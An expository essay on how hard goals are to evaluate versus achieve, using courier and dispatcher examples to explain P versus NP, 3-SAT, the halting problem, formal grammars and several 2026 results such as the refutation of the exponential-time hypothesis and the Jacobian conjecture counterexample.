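# Goals That Are Hard to Evaluate and Goals That Are Hard to Optimize For

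## Scoring an outcome, predicting a plan's results, and searching for a good plan

A goal can be hard in two ways. It can be hard to tell whether an outcome satisfies the goal, and it can be hard to find actions that bring such an outcome about. Computer scientists have studied the gap between recognizing a solution and finding one for half a century, chiefly through the P versus NP problem, which asks in effect whether the gap is real. Philosophers of artificial intelligence run into the same gap when they argue about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. (A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else.)

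In the Arbital encyclopedia article *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains the thesis with an example about paperclips. Suppose that rich aliens promised humanity a fortune for every paperclip it made. Anyone who accepted the offer would have to work out how many paperclips a given policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) would produce, and how to find a policy that would produce many. Neither problem would take an especially large amount of computation to solve. Yudkowsky concludes that an unpaid agent that simply wanted paperclips could solve both just as well.

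*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the general thesis that intelligence and final goals are separate axes along which possible agents can vary freely. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He allows for some exceptions. For instance, a very unintelligent system might not have enough memory to hold a very complex goal. A logically possible combination of intelligence and goals may also be hard to build.

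Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the claim. The weak form holds that for any tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form holds that pursuing the goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself, so the agent need not be inefficient, convoluted or blind to parts of its own reasoning. If every possible paperclip maximizer had to be a bit stupid to keep wanting paperclips, the weak form could still be true, but the strong form would be false. Both forms depend on how difficult a goal is, and a goal may be easy to check but very hard to pursue, or the reverse. Anyone who offers a difficult goal as a counterexample therefore has to say what is difficult about it.

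### Three tasks for a courier

Suppose a courier has to deliver parcels to twenty addresses with one van and return to the depot by five o'clock. An outcome is a complete account of how the day went. The courier's goal is a rule for judging outcomes. It can be a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, such as one point per parcel delivered minus a tenth of a point per kilometre driven. It can also be a yes-or-no condition, such as every parcel being delivered to the right address and the van being back by five. Such a condition is a utility function with two values, 1 for yes and 0 for no.

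*Outcome evaluation* means computing how well a fully described outcome satisfies the goal. This is easy for the courier's goal, because somebody can read the log, tick off the parcels and look at the time of return. If the goal were instead to leave each customer better off over a lifetime, working out the score might take a great deal of thought, even with every fact written down.

*Plan evaluation* means computing how well a given plan can be expected to do, which requires predicting its outcomes as well as scoring them. Suppose the courier has chosen an order of stops that takes seven hours on clear roads, and has eight hours available. The bridge is jammed on 30% of days and the high street on 20%, independently of each other, and each jam adds 40 minutes. The van is late only if both are jammed, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the plan succeeds with probability 0.94.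 This calculation is easy to do by hand for two streets. With thirty streets, each either clear or jammed, there are 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion, and the obvious method is to go through all of them.

In symbols, if U(o) is the utility of outcome o and P(o | π) is the probability that plan π leads to it, the value of the plan is

V(π) = Σ P(o | π) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. When the goal is a yes-or-no condition, V(π) is simply the chance of success. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, define the value of a plan in this way, as the probability that it reaches a goal state, and count a plan as successful if this probability lies above some threshold.

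*Optimization* means finding a plan that scores high enough, or the one that scores highest. Twenty stops can come in 20! orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and a computer that scored a billion of them per second would need 77 years to score them all. Cleverer methods are far faster, but they also become too slow as the number of stops grows.

Theorists usually replace the search with the threshold question, a yes-or-no question about whether any plan scores above a stated level. Very little is lost by doing this. Suppose the courier only cares about distance and has a machine that can check whether any route is shorter than a given length. If the shortest route is under 1,000 kilometres, the courier can find its length to within a metre by asking about twenty questions, each halving the remaining range. The courier can then find the route itself by removing roads one at a time and checking whether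 a route of that length still exists.

Yudkowsky's question about how many paperclips a policy would yield concerns plan evaluation, and his question about finding a good policy concerns optimization. He doesn't ask separately about outcome evaluation, presumably because finished paperclips are easy to count. Outcomes can be harder to evaluate for other goals.

### Missing information

Missing information can also limit how well a plan does, however much computing power the planner has. Suppose two suburbs lie two hours apart, with a courier's depot halfway between them. At ten o'clock a clinic in one of the suburbs will request a pickup within half an hour, with equal chances for each suburb. The van cannot be within half an hour of both at ten, so no plan succeeds more than half the time. A courier who learned at the depot at nine which clinic would call would succeed every time. A faster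 computer wouldn't help a courier who doesn't know, because it is already obvious that the best plan is to drive to one of the suburbs and that this works half the time.

Computer scientists treat this as a subject of its own. The slides for *Algorithms under uncertainty*, a 2011 course at ECI, a computing school in Buenos Aires, list lack of information alongside computational hardness as a hurdle in algorithm design. They open with the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates one a day in random order. The employer could easily pick the best candidate after seeing everyone's scores, but if each candidate must be accepted or rejected on the spot, even the optimal rule picks the best one only about 37% of the time when the list is long.

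The competitive ratio is the standard measure of how much an algorithm loses by not knowing future requests. It compares, in the worst case, what the algorithm achieves as requests arrive with what it could have achieved had it known them all beforehand. Lecture notes from TU Darmstadt interpret limits on this ratio as the loss in quality due to imperfect information. In planning theory, a Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that always sees the current state of the world, and a partially observable MDP (POMDP) models one that gets only signals about the state.

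Outcome evaluation, as defined above, starts from a full description of the outcome, so difficulty in getting that description doesn't count as difficulty in evaluation. For example, a courier who leaves a parcel on a porch and never hears whether the customer found it can't tell whether the delivery worked. The scoring rule is still simple, and a phone call to the customer would provide the missing information.

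### How computer scientists grade difficulty

The usual measure of difficulty is worst-case running time, the number of steps an algorithm takes on the slowest input of size n. Theorists look at how this number grows with n. Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains that they call an algorithm efficient if its running time is bounded by some polynomial in n, such as n², and inefficient if the time grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. This distinction is a bit crude, since, as Aaronson points out, an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps would be useless and one that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be fine. But in practice it has matched what people can and can't compute often enough that theorists are comfortable with it. A problem is *intractable* if it is solvable in principle but every algorithm for it needs resources that grow too fast.

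Hardness is therefore a property of a family of problem instances, not of a single instance. For any one list of twenty addresses, some very fast program prints the best route without calculating anything. Somebody still has to find that program, but it exists, so asking how running time grows makes no sense for a single list. Calling route planning hard is a claim about all lists of addresses, of every length. The same is true of goals. "Make paperclips on Earth, starting today" is one instance, so it has no complexity in this sense until somebody specifies the larger family of tasks it belongs to.

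A hard family of problems may still contain many easy ones. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow remarks in the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P and NP could be different and existing solvers could still work perfectly well on the problems people care about.

**P** is the class of yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. Checking whether a given route is shorter than 100 kilometres is in P, since an algorithm only has to add up the distances between the stops.

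**NP** is the class of problems for which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of extra information that makes the answer quick to check. Whether there is *any* route through all the addresses shorter than 100 kilometres is in NP, with the route itself as the certificate. Nothing comparable is known for a "no": a courier who says that no such route exists has, in general, no short way to prove it. (The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial", and not, as people often assume, for "non-polynomial". Every problem in P is also in NP.)

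**PP** covers counting questions, which ask whether more than half of a possibly enormous set of cases pass some quick test. Suppose a van has a fixed route and there are thirty streets, each as likely to be jammed as clear. A PP question is whether the van gets home by five in more than half of the roughly one billion combinations. One bad day doesn't settle what happens in the majority of them, so the short certificates of NP don't help. The related class #P asks for the exact count, and Littman and colleagues note that PP and #P are equally powerful when used as subroutines. A courier could also estimate the proportion by simulating a few thousand random days. That is often good enough, and it fails only when the true proportion is too close to one half to determine from the sample which side it is on.

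**PSPACE** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, a hostile road authority might close another street after each one the van drives down, for as many rounds as there are stops. Deciding whether the courier can be sure of finishing, whatever the authority does, is a PSPACE problem. There are exponentially many possible sequences of moves, but a computer can go through them one at a time and reuse the same memory.

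A problem is **complete** for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for a complete problem would give fast algorithms for the whole class. The courier's threshold question is the travelling salesperson problem, which is NP-complete. Fortnow counts tens of thousands of other NP-complete problems, including coloring a map with three colors and finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another. Either all of these problems have efficient algorithms or none do. Theorists call a problem *hard* for a class when they know that every problem in the class translates into it, but not that it belongs to the class.

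An **oracle** is an imaginary subroutine that answers any question from a given class in a single step. A superscript shows the class, so NP with a PP oracle is written NP^PP. Littman and colleagues describe it as the set of problems solvable by guessing an answer and then checking it with a PP computation. For the courier, one such problem is deciding whether any order of stops gets the van home by five with a probability above 90%. The guess is the order, and the check is a plan evaluation. Littman and colleagues proved that evaluating a fixed sequence of actions is PP-complete and that deciding whether a good enough sequence exists is NP^PP-complete. Both results assume a compact description of the world, which gives rules for how each fact changes instead of listing every possible state.

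A problem is **undecidable** if no single algorithm answers it correctly for all inputs, however long it runs. The classic example is the *Entscheidungsproblem*, David Hilbert's hope for a mechanical procedure that would settle any mathematical statement. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can even determine whether any given statement is provable, disprovable or neither in a given formal system. Aaronson recounts how Kurt Gödel, in a 1956 letter, asked instead whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. This is decidable, because a computer could try all the roughly 2ⁿ strings of that length. The courier's problem is also decidable, because the stops can be ordered in only finitely many ways. But a decidable problem can still be intractable. With n = 1,000, the universe would have decayed into a thin mix of black holes and radiation long before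 the computer finished trying every string.

### What rests on P versus NP

P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly (the class NP) can also be solved quickly (the class P). It was still open in early December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Most specialists believe the two classes differ. Fortnow does too, but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

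So most hardness results are conditional. The courier's problem is NP-complete, which means it has no efficient algorithm if P ≠ NP. The same assumption would make the complete problems of PP, NP^PP and PSPACE intractable, since all three classes contain NP. Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that theorists rely on such assumptions because they lack the tools to prove strong lower bounds outright.

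Many theorists relied on the exponential-time hypothesis, an assumption that was refuted in 2026. It said that 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem about whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. This also refuted the strong version of the hypothesis, one of the assumptions that Fortnow's 2016 post had called unlikely to be disproved soon. It did not refute P ≠ NP, which is a weaker claim, because the new algorithm is still much slower than polynomial. The algorithm doesn't help the courier either. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), translating a travelling salesperson problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the advantage disappears. The best algorithms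 for a route with n stops still take roughly 2ⁿ steps, which is about a million for twenty stops and about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

Another 2026 result went in the opposite direction. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, by showing that the permanent, a function of a table of numbers, has no polynomial-size formula-like circuit built from additions and multiplications. This doesn't settle P versus NP, because such circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computers. Fortnow adds in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that nobody knows whether ordinary computers can solve the counting problems in #P in polynomial time.

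A few hardness results don't depend on unproven assumptions. Theorists have proved that some problems are undecidable and that some decidable problems outside NP have no polynomial-time algorithm.

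## Goals that are easy to check but hard to achieve

Suppose a dispatcher must send each of four parcels, a, b, c and d, in either the morning or the afternoon. Five shops have each made three requests about the timing, and a shop is satisfied if the dispatcher meets at least one of its requests.

- Shop 1: a in the morning, b in the morning, or c in the morning
- Shop 2: a in the afternoon, b in the morning, or d in the morning
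- Shop 3: b in the afternoon, c in the afternoon, or d in the morning
- Shop 4: a in the afternoon, b in the afternoon, or d in the afternoon
- Shop 5: a in the afternoon, b in the afternoon, or c in the morning

The dispatcher wants all five shops to be content. Logicians would write this goal as a formula, with "true" for morning, "false" for afternoon, ¬ for "not", ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and":

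(a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ b ∨ d) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ d) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬d) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c)

Each bracket is a clause. An assignment sets every letter to true or false, and 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether at least one assignment makes every clause true.

Checking an assignment is easy. Say a and b go out in the morning and c and d in the afternoon. Shop 1 is content because of a, shop 2 because of b, shop 3 because of c and shop 4 because of d. None of shop 5's wishes came true, so this assignment fails. If the dispatcher instead sends a, c and d in the morning and b in the afternoon, all five shops are content. Each check takes at most 15 look-ups, three per clause.

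Finding a good assignment can take longer than checking one. Four parcels allow 2⁴ = 16 assignments, of which seven work, so a dispatcher who tries them one by one needs at most ten tries to find one. If none worked, the dispatcher would need all 16 tries to learn that. Each extra parcel doubles the number of assignments. With 100 parcels there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need 40 trillion years to try them all. Checking one of them against 400 clauses would still take at most 1,200 look-ups.

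### From evaluating to optimizing by enumeration

Anyone who can list all the plans and evaluate each of them can also optimize, by scoring the plans one after another and keeping the best so far. With N plans and t steps per evaluation, this takes roughly N × t steps and hardly any memory beyond what one evaluation needs. If a plan consists of n yes-or-no choices, N is 2ⁿ.

When the list of plans is finite and an algorithm can evaluate each one, optimization is always possible in principle, though it may be slow, because the algorithm can check every plan and keep the best. This requires evaluating plans, not just outcomes. In 3-SAT the assignment is both the plan and the outcome, so there is nothing to predict. A courier who can score a finished day but can't predict the traffic can't find the best plan this way, because they can't score plans in advance.

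Enumeration only sets an upper limit on the computation needed, and some goals with huge numbers of candidates are easy to optimize for. One example, from the computer scientist Ben Recht's *Galactus the Devourer* (2026), is maximum matching, the problem of forming as many pairs as possible when only some pairs are allowed. In 1965 Jack Edmonds pointed out that listing every matching and picking the largest would be a correct algorithm but not a "good" one, and found another whose running time grows like n⁴, where n is the number of things to be paired. If 40 drivers have to share 20 vans and some refuse to ride together, there are up to 3 × 10²³ ways to pair them all off, but 40⁴ is only about 2.6 million.

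For other problems, the best known methods still take exponential time, but with a smaller exponent than brute force. Subset Sum, for example, is the problem of deciding whether some of 40 parcels together weigh exactly one tonne. Brute force checks about a trillion subsets. A faster method splits the parcels into two lots of 20, lists the million or so possible weights from each lot, sorts both lists and looks for a weight from each that add up to a tonne. For n parcels, this takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps instead of 2^n. According to the survey *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (2026), researchers have also improved on brute force for Hamiltonian Cycle, graph coloring and bin packing.

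Solvers can beat enumeration on 3-SAT too. Each clause needs at least one wish to come true, so a solver can pick a clause and try three cases: the first wish comes true; the first doesn't but the second does; only the third does. These cases fix one, two and three variables respectively, and the number of steps grows like 1.84ⁿ. A more careful version that Monien and Speckenmeyer published in 1985 takes about 1.62ⁿ steps, as Cook notes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026). Later randomized methods reduced this to about 1.31ⁿ. For 100 variables, leaving out smaller factors, enumeration takes about 10³⁰ steps and these randomized methods take less than 10¹². If each clause has only two wishes, the problem is solvable in polynomial time.

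### From a yes-or-no answer to a solution

Suppose the dispatcher has a machine that only determines whether a formula has a satisfying assignment. The dispatcher can still use it to find an assignment by fixing one parcel at a time.

1. Can all five shops be content? Yes.
2. Can they be if a goes out in the morning? Yes, so the dispatcher fixes a in the morning.
3. Can they be if b goes out in the morning as well? No, so b goes in the afternoon.
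4. With those two fixed, can c go in the morning? Yes.
5. Can d go in the morning too? Yes.

A procedure that decides whether a Boolean formula can be satisfied can also be used to find an assignment that satisfies it. The procedure first checks the whole formula. If it can be satisfied, we set the first variable to true and check the formula again. If it can no longer be satisfied, we set that variable to false instead, then move on to the next one. Setting a variable removes the clauses that are now true and deletes false terms from the rest, so the same procedure can check the shorter formula. For n variables this takes at most n + 1 checks, so finding an assignment is at most about n times as much work as deciding whether one exists.

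This machine is also a kind of evaluator, but it checks whether the dispatcher's choices in an unfinished assignment can still lead to success. The easy check in 3-SAT works only on complete assignments, so it gives little guidance during the search. Someone who could check unfinished plans just as easily would hardly need to search.

### "Short enough" and "shortest"

A small change of wording can make an easily checked goal hard to check. Suppose a courier logs a 96-kilometre round trip through twenty stops. If the goal was a tour under 100 kilometres, adding up the distances shows that the courier met it. If the goal was the *shortest* tour, the total isn't enough, because there might be a tour of 95 kilometres. To be the shortest, the courier's tour must be no longer than any other possible tour, and twenty stops allow more than 10¹⁸ of them.

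A utility function that subtracts one point per kilometre is easy to evaluate, but one that gives one point for the shortest possible tour and zero for any other is hard to evaluate, even with a full description of the day. Yet a perfect optimizer would drive a tour of the same length under either function.

Some shortest tours probably have no short proof of optimality. If they all had one, a courier could prove that no tour under 100 kilometres exists by presenting the shortest tour, its length of, say, 104 kilometres, and the proof that no tour is shorter. Every "no" to the threshold question would then have a short certificate. Because the problem is NP-complete, the same would hold for every problem in NP, which most theorists doubt. Cook argues more generally in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that showing a solution proves that one exists, but someone who claims that there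 is none has to know when they have looked hard enough.

Some optimization problems do come with certificates of optimality. Cook mentions linear programming, in which both the score and the constraints are weighted sums. Suppose a van can carry at most 40 parcels and 60 kilograms. Heavy parcels weigh 2 kilograms and pay €3, and light ones weigh 1 kilogram and pay €2. A load of 20 heavy and 20 light parcels pays €100. With h heavy and l light parcels, the limits are h + l ≤ 40 and 2h + l ≤ 60. Adding these gives 3h + 2l ≤ 100. The left side is the load's pay in euros, so no load can pay more than €100.

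Asking for less can also help. The courier can easily find a tour at most twice as long as the shortest one. The courier first finds the shortest network of roads that connects all the stops, which takes polynomial time. The shortest tour without its last leg also connects all the stops, so it can't be shorter than this network. Driving along every road of the network once in each direction gives a round trip twice as long as the network, and therefore at most twice as long as the shortest tour.

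### What the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis changed

As methods for 3-SAT improved from 2ⁿ to 1.62ⁿ and then 1.31ⁿ, theorists wondered how far the base could fall. The exponential-time hypothesis amounted to the claim that it could not get arbitrarily close to 1. The algorithm that OpenAI released in October 2026 showed that it can. On Computational Complexity, Fortnow gives its running time for a formula with n variables and m clauses as

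(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n),

where each O hides a constant. It works for k-SAT, the version with up to k wishes per clause, for any fixed k. What matters is the ratio of log log n to √log n, because the exponent is n times this ratio. It tends to zero, but extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and the hidden constant set to 1 for illustration, the ratio is 1 at 65,536 variables. It only falls to one half at 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷.

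The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments, so it would show that seven of the dispatcher's 16 assignments work. This count has the same form as evaluating a plan whose outcome depends on chance. If the dispatcher tossed a coin for each parcel, the probability of satisfying all five shops would be 7/16. Anthropic's algorithm, published in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), counts solutions too. An internal Claude model had found the core of that algorithm on October 16 without human input. By the end of November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an 18-page elementary proof, which Cook describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

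The algorithm doesn't speed up the courier's route planning, because translating Traveling Salesman into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Fortnow says the same of Subset Sum. A straightforward translation of the courier's problem needs a variable for every pair of a stop and a position, such as "the bakery comes third", so 100 stops need 10,000 variables and n stops need n². If the 3-SAT algorithm takes 2^(εN) steps on N variables, it takes 2^(εn²) steps here. To match the roughly 2ⁿ steps of the best existing route-planning algorithms, ε would have to be as small as 1/n. But ε shrinks far more slowly than that, so translating is slower than using those algorithms, however many stops there are. Fortnow adds that a 3-SAT algorithm would have to be far faster than this to give every problem in NP a subexponential algorithm. Its exponent would have to grow more slowly than any fixed power of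 n, such as √n or even n^0.01, whereas the new algorithm's exponent grows almost as fast as n itself.

The refutation also removed the support for many other hardness results, including some lower bounds in planning theory. For example, one way to find k people who are all friends with each other in a group of n is to check every set of k, which takes about nᵏ steps. Theorists had shown that no method is much faster if the hypothesis holds. That argument no longer works, but as Fortnow points out, the implications of a false hypothesis can still be true.

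None of this makes actual formulas any quicker to solve. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Stefan Szeider of TU Wien uses OpenAI's own parameters to calculate how large a formula must be before the algorithm does anything cleverer than try every assignment. Szeider finds that the version in the main text tries every assignment on all formulas with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables. A version in an appendix does the same below 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store a formula of that size. Recht calls methods like this "galactic algorithms", meaning that their running times are too long for anyone ever to use them.

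An asymptotic result describes how the computing resources needed grow as problems become larger without limit. It can be true and important without implying anything about any problem that will ever come up. The same is true of hardness results, so a proof that P ≠ NP would not, by itself, show that any particular formula with 100 variables is infeasible to solve.

### RSA-896

Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard as far as anyone knows. The RSA encryption system depends on this. Cryptographers published a set of such products, the RSA challenge numbers, as test cases. One of them, RSA-896, has 896 binary digits, or 270 decimal digits.

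Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored the number RSA-896 on September 19, 2026 with the help of Claude. His page *RSA-896* (2026) lists the number and its two prime factors, each 135 digits long. Anyone can check the result by multiplying the factors. Long multiplication takes 135 × 135 = 18,225 single-digit multiplications, which a computer does in a fraction of a second.

*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that finding the factors took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is equivalent to around 1,100 graphics processors running at once. Claude's part was to adapt existing factoring software to run on them. The previous record had been set only 16 days earlier, on September 3, when Eric Lu announced the factors of RSA-260, which has 862 binary digits (Cook, *New RSA number factored*, 2026).

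These records came from better engineering, with no new mathematical attack on RSA. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the subject, estimates that RSA-2048, a number of the size commonly used today, would be about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896 by the same method. At 30 GPU-years for RSA-896, RSA-2048 would take about a trillion GPU-years.

Factoring differs from 3-SAT in two ways. First, a computer can quickly determine that RSA-896 is not prime without finding either factor, so knowing that factors exist doesn't lead to them. The dispatcher's trick needs a more specific question, such as whether the number has a prime factor below a given limit. Halving the range with each answer would then reveal the smaller factor after about 450 questions. Second, the full list of prime factors is a certificate for either answer to this question. Theorists therefore doubt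 that factoring is NP-complete, and it could turn out to be easy even if P ≠ NP.

### The Jacobian conjecture

In mathematics, the goal may be to find a counterexample. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which send each point to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old coordinates. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, then close enough to any given point, the map sends different points to different places. The conjecture was that such a map never sends two points to the same place, however far apart they are, and that another polynomial map reverses it.

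On July 20, 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the map. The map takes the point (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

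- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). The third output coordinate is easy to check by hand. It is 0 for the first point, 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 for the second, and −2 − 4.5 + 6.5 = 0 for the third. The other two coordinates take a few more lines, and the determinant is a routine calculation. Ramos and colleagues also confirmed the result in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

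In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calls checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification", but he thinks brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. The counterexample is a map of degree seven in three variables. The Jacobian determinant of such a map could have 1,329 non-constant coefficients, all of which must vanish, while each of the map's three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

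Mathematicians have since found a simpler way to understand the map, as multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which can be the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic. This is why the map sends three points to the same place. Under a suitable normalization, pairs that lie close together always give different cubics, as the counterexample requires. The remaining step is to cut out a piece of the space of pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows by calculation that this works, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. Someone who started from this idea would have had far fewer maps to try.

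The conjecture is still open in two dimensions. A counterexample there might be just as easy to check, but the failure to find one so far doesn't prove that none exists, just as a courier who hasn't found a shorter tour can't conclude that there isn't one.

### Hard families and single cases

RSA-896 and the Jacobian counterexample are single problems, but worst-case hardness is a property of a whole family of problems, many of which may be easy. For instance, if every shop had at least one morning wish, the dispatcher could satisfy every shop by sending everything out in the morning, even with a million parcels. According to lecture notes from MIT CSAIL, solvers often handle SAT very efficiently in practice, though some practical instances still take them exponential time. Cryptographers need more than worst-case hardness because a cipher or hash function is useless unless nearly all of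 its instances are hard.

People hear much more about factored numbers and refuted conjectures than about failed searches, so the two successes don't show that solutions are usually easy to find with enough computing power or ingenuity. The two cases also succeeded for different reasons. Factoring RSA-896 took a known method and a lot of hardware, so researchers can estimate how much computation larger numbers would need. Finding the Jacobian map depended on a structure that makes most of the search unnecessary, and nobody can say in advance whether the next problem has one.

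So a proof that a family of goals is NP-hard doesn't show that a particular goal in it is too hard to achieve. That also depends on the case's size and structure, and on whether the agent needs the best solution or only a good one. For the courier with twenty stops, a standard method finds even the shortest tour in a few hundred million steps, which take a computer seconds. (The rough figure of 2ⁿ leaves out a factor of about n².)

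## Goals that are hard to check but easy to achieve

Writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, takes one line, such as a command to print "hello", but deciding whether a program somebody else wrote halts is impossible in general. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth uses this example in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Wentworth observes that people who think a lot about P versus NP often conclude that checking a solution is easier than finding one, but this conclusion covers only the problems in NP, which Wentworth calls "rather a less impressive claim".

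"A program that halts" is a yes-or-no goal for which optimization is trivial, while outcome evaluation is undecidable.

### Why no program can decide halting

Suppose somebody had written a program H that could take any program and any input and always say correctly whether the program halts on that input. Anyone could then use H to write a program D that works like this:

1. Read the text of a program p.
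2. Use H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text.
3. If the answer is yes, loop forever. If the answer is no, stop.

We can now run D on its own text. If D halts, then H returned yes in step 2, so D loops forever. If D doesn't halt, then H returned no, so D halts. Both cases are contradictory, so H can't exist, whether or not P = NP.

Like other hardness results, this one is about a whole family of cases. It rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs, but a correct answer may still be possible for any particular program.

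Rice's theorem extends the result beyond halting. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program's input-output behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, say that a route planner is valid if it turns every list of addresses into a route that visits each address once. A valid planner is easy to write, because it can return the addresses in the order given. Checking planners in general is impossible, because for any program q, we can build a planner that first runs q, ignores the result, and then returns the addresses in the order given. This planner is valid exactly if q halts, so a method for checking planners would also decide halting.

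### Multiplying two primes

A commenter under Wentworth's post suggests semiprimes as a better example. A semiprime is a number with exactly two prime factors, such as 15 = 3 × 5. A computer can make a large one by finding two large primes and multiplying them. About one in 2,300 numbers with 1,000 digits is prime, and computers can test for primality quickly, so trying random odd numbers will usually produce a prime within a few thousand attempts.

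Checking is much harder for a stranger who sees only the product. The stranger can quickly establish that the number isn't prime, but it might have three or more prime factors, and nobody knows a general way to rule this out that is much faster than factoring the number. Even small numbers of the two kinds look alike, such as 10,403, which is the semiprime 101 × 103, and 10,127, which is 13 × 19 × 41. Someone who divided 10,403 by successive primes would need 26 divisions to find a factor. For a product of two 1,000-digit primes, factoring is far out of reach, as the RSA records show.

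Cook uses two primes of this size to illustrate the opposite point, that checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. The examples are compatible because Cook's checker gets the two factors and can confirm them in a split second, while the stranger gets only the product.

Semiprimes also differ from halting programs in that the easy way to produce them gives hard cases. Multiplying two primes produces a number that is hard to check, because the producer knows the factors but leaves them out. The easy way to write a halting program is to avoid loops and recursive calls, and the result is easy to check because any program without them must halt. Someone who writes programs this way would never write the ones that are hard to check.

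There is a limit to how hard such objects can be to recognize. Suppose a producer works in polynomial time, makes random choices by tossing coins, and only makes objects that satisfy the goal. A checker with a record of the coin tosses could repeat the work and see whether the same object came out. The record is therefore a certificate, so recognizing this producer's output is a problem in NP. The problem may be intractable, but it is decidable, and it would be easy if P = NP. If the producer used no randomness, the checker could rerun it without a record.

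### Formal grammars

A formal grammar is a set of rules for building strings of symbols. One grammar has two rules: replace S with ab, or replace S with aSb. Starting from S, applying the longer rule twice and then the shorter one once gives aSb, aaSbb, and finally aaabbb. Producing a string means applying rules until no S is left, while checking one means finding out whether any sequence of rules leads to it.

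Peyrichou (2026), in *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry*, compares how much computation these tasks take for the main classes of grammar. The table omits constant factors and assumes a fixed grammar, with n as the length of the string. Its entry for producing context-sensitive strings differs from Peyrichou's, for reasons given below.

| Class of grammar | Checking whether a given string belongs | Producing some string that belongs |
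|---|---|---|
| Regular: rules extend the string at one end | n | n |
| Context-free: rules replace one symbol, whatever surrounds it | n³ by the standard method, n^2.37 by the best known | n to n² |
| Mildly context-sensitive: a modest extension, used to model human languages | n⁶ | n² to n³ |
| Context-sensitive: rules may depend on neighboring symbols | PSPACE-complete | no general polynomial bound |
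| Unrestricted | undecidable | no computable bound |

Checking whether a context-free grammar can produce a given string of 100 symbols takes about a million steps with the standard method, while producing a string of that length takes between 100 and 10,000. The method works out which grammar symbols could have produced each stretch of the string. A string of n symbols has about n²/2 stretches, and each can be split in up to n places, so the number of steps grows as n³. For mildly context-sensitive grammars, checking a string of the same length takes about 10¹² steps, and producing one takes 10⁴ to 10⁶.

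Peyrichou gives a bound of n³ for producing context-sensitive strings, arguing that a string of length n takes at most n rule applications. This limit holds only if every rule makes the string longer. Context-sensitive rules can also replace symbols without adding any, and some strings then take exponentially many steps to derive. If every rule does lengthen the string, checking also takes only polynomial time.

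Some goals are PSPACE-complete to check but easy to achieve. In the courier's contest with the hostile road authority, for example, deciding whether the courier can be sure of reaching every address in a given town is PSPACE-complete. But it is easy to design a town in which the courier is sure to succeed, by putting every address in the depot's own courtyard, where there are no streets to close.

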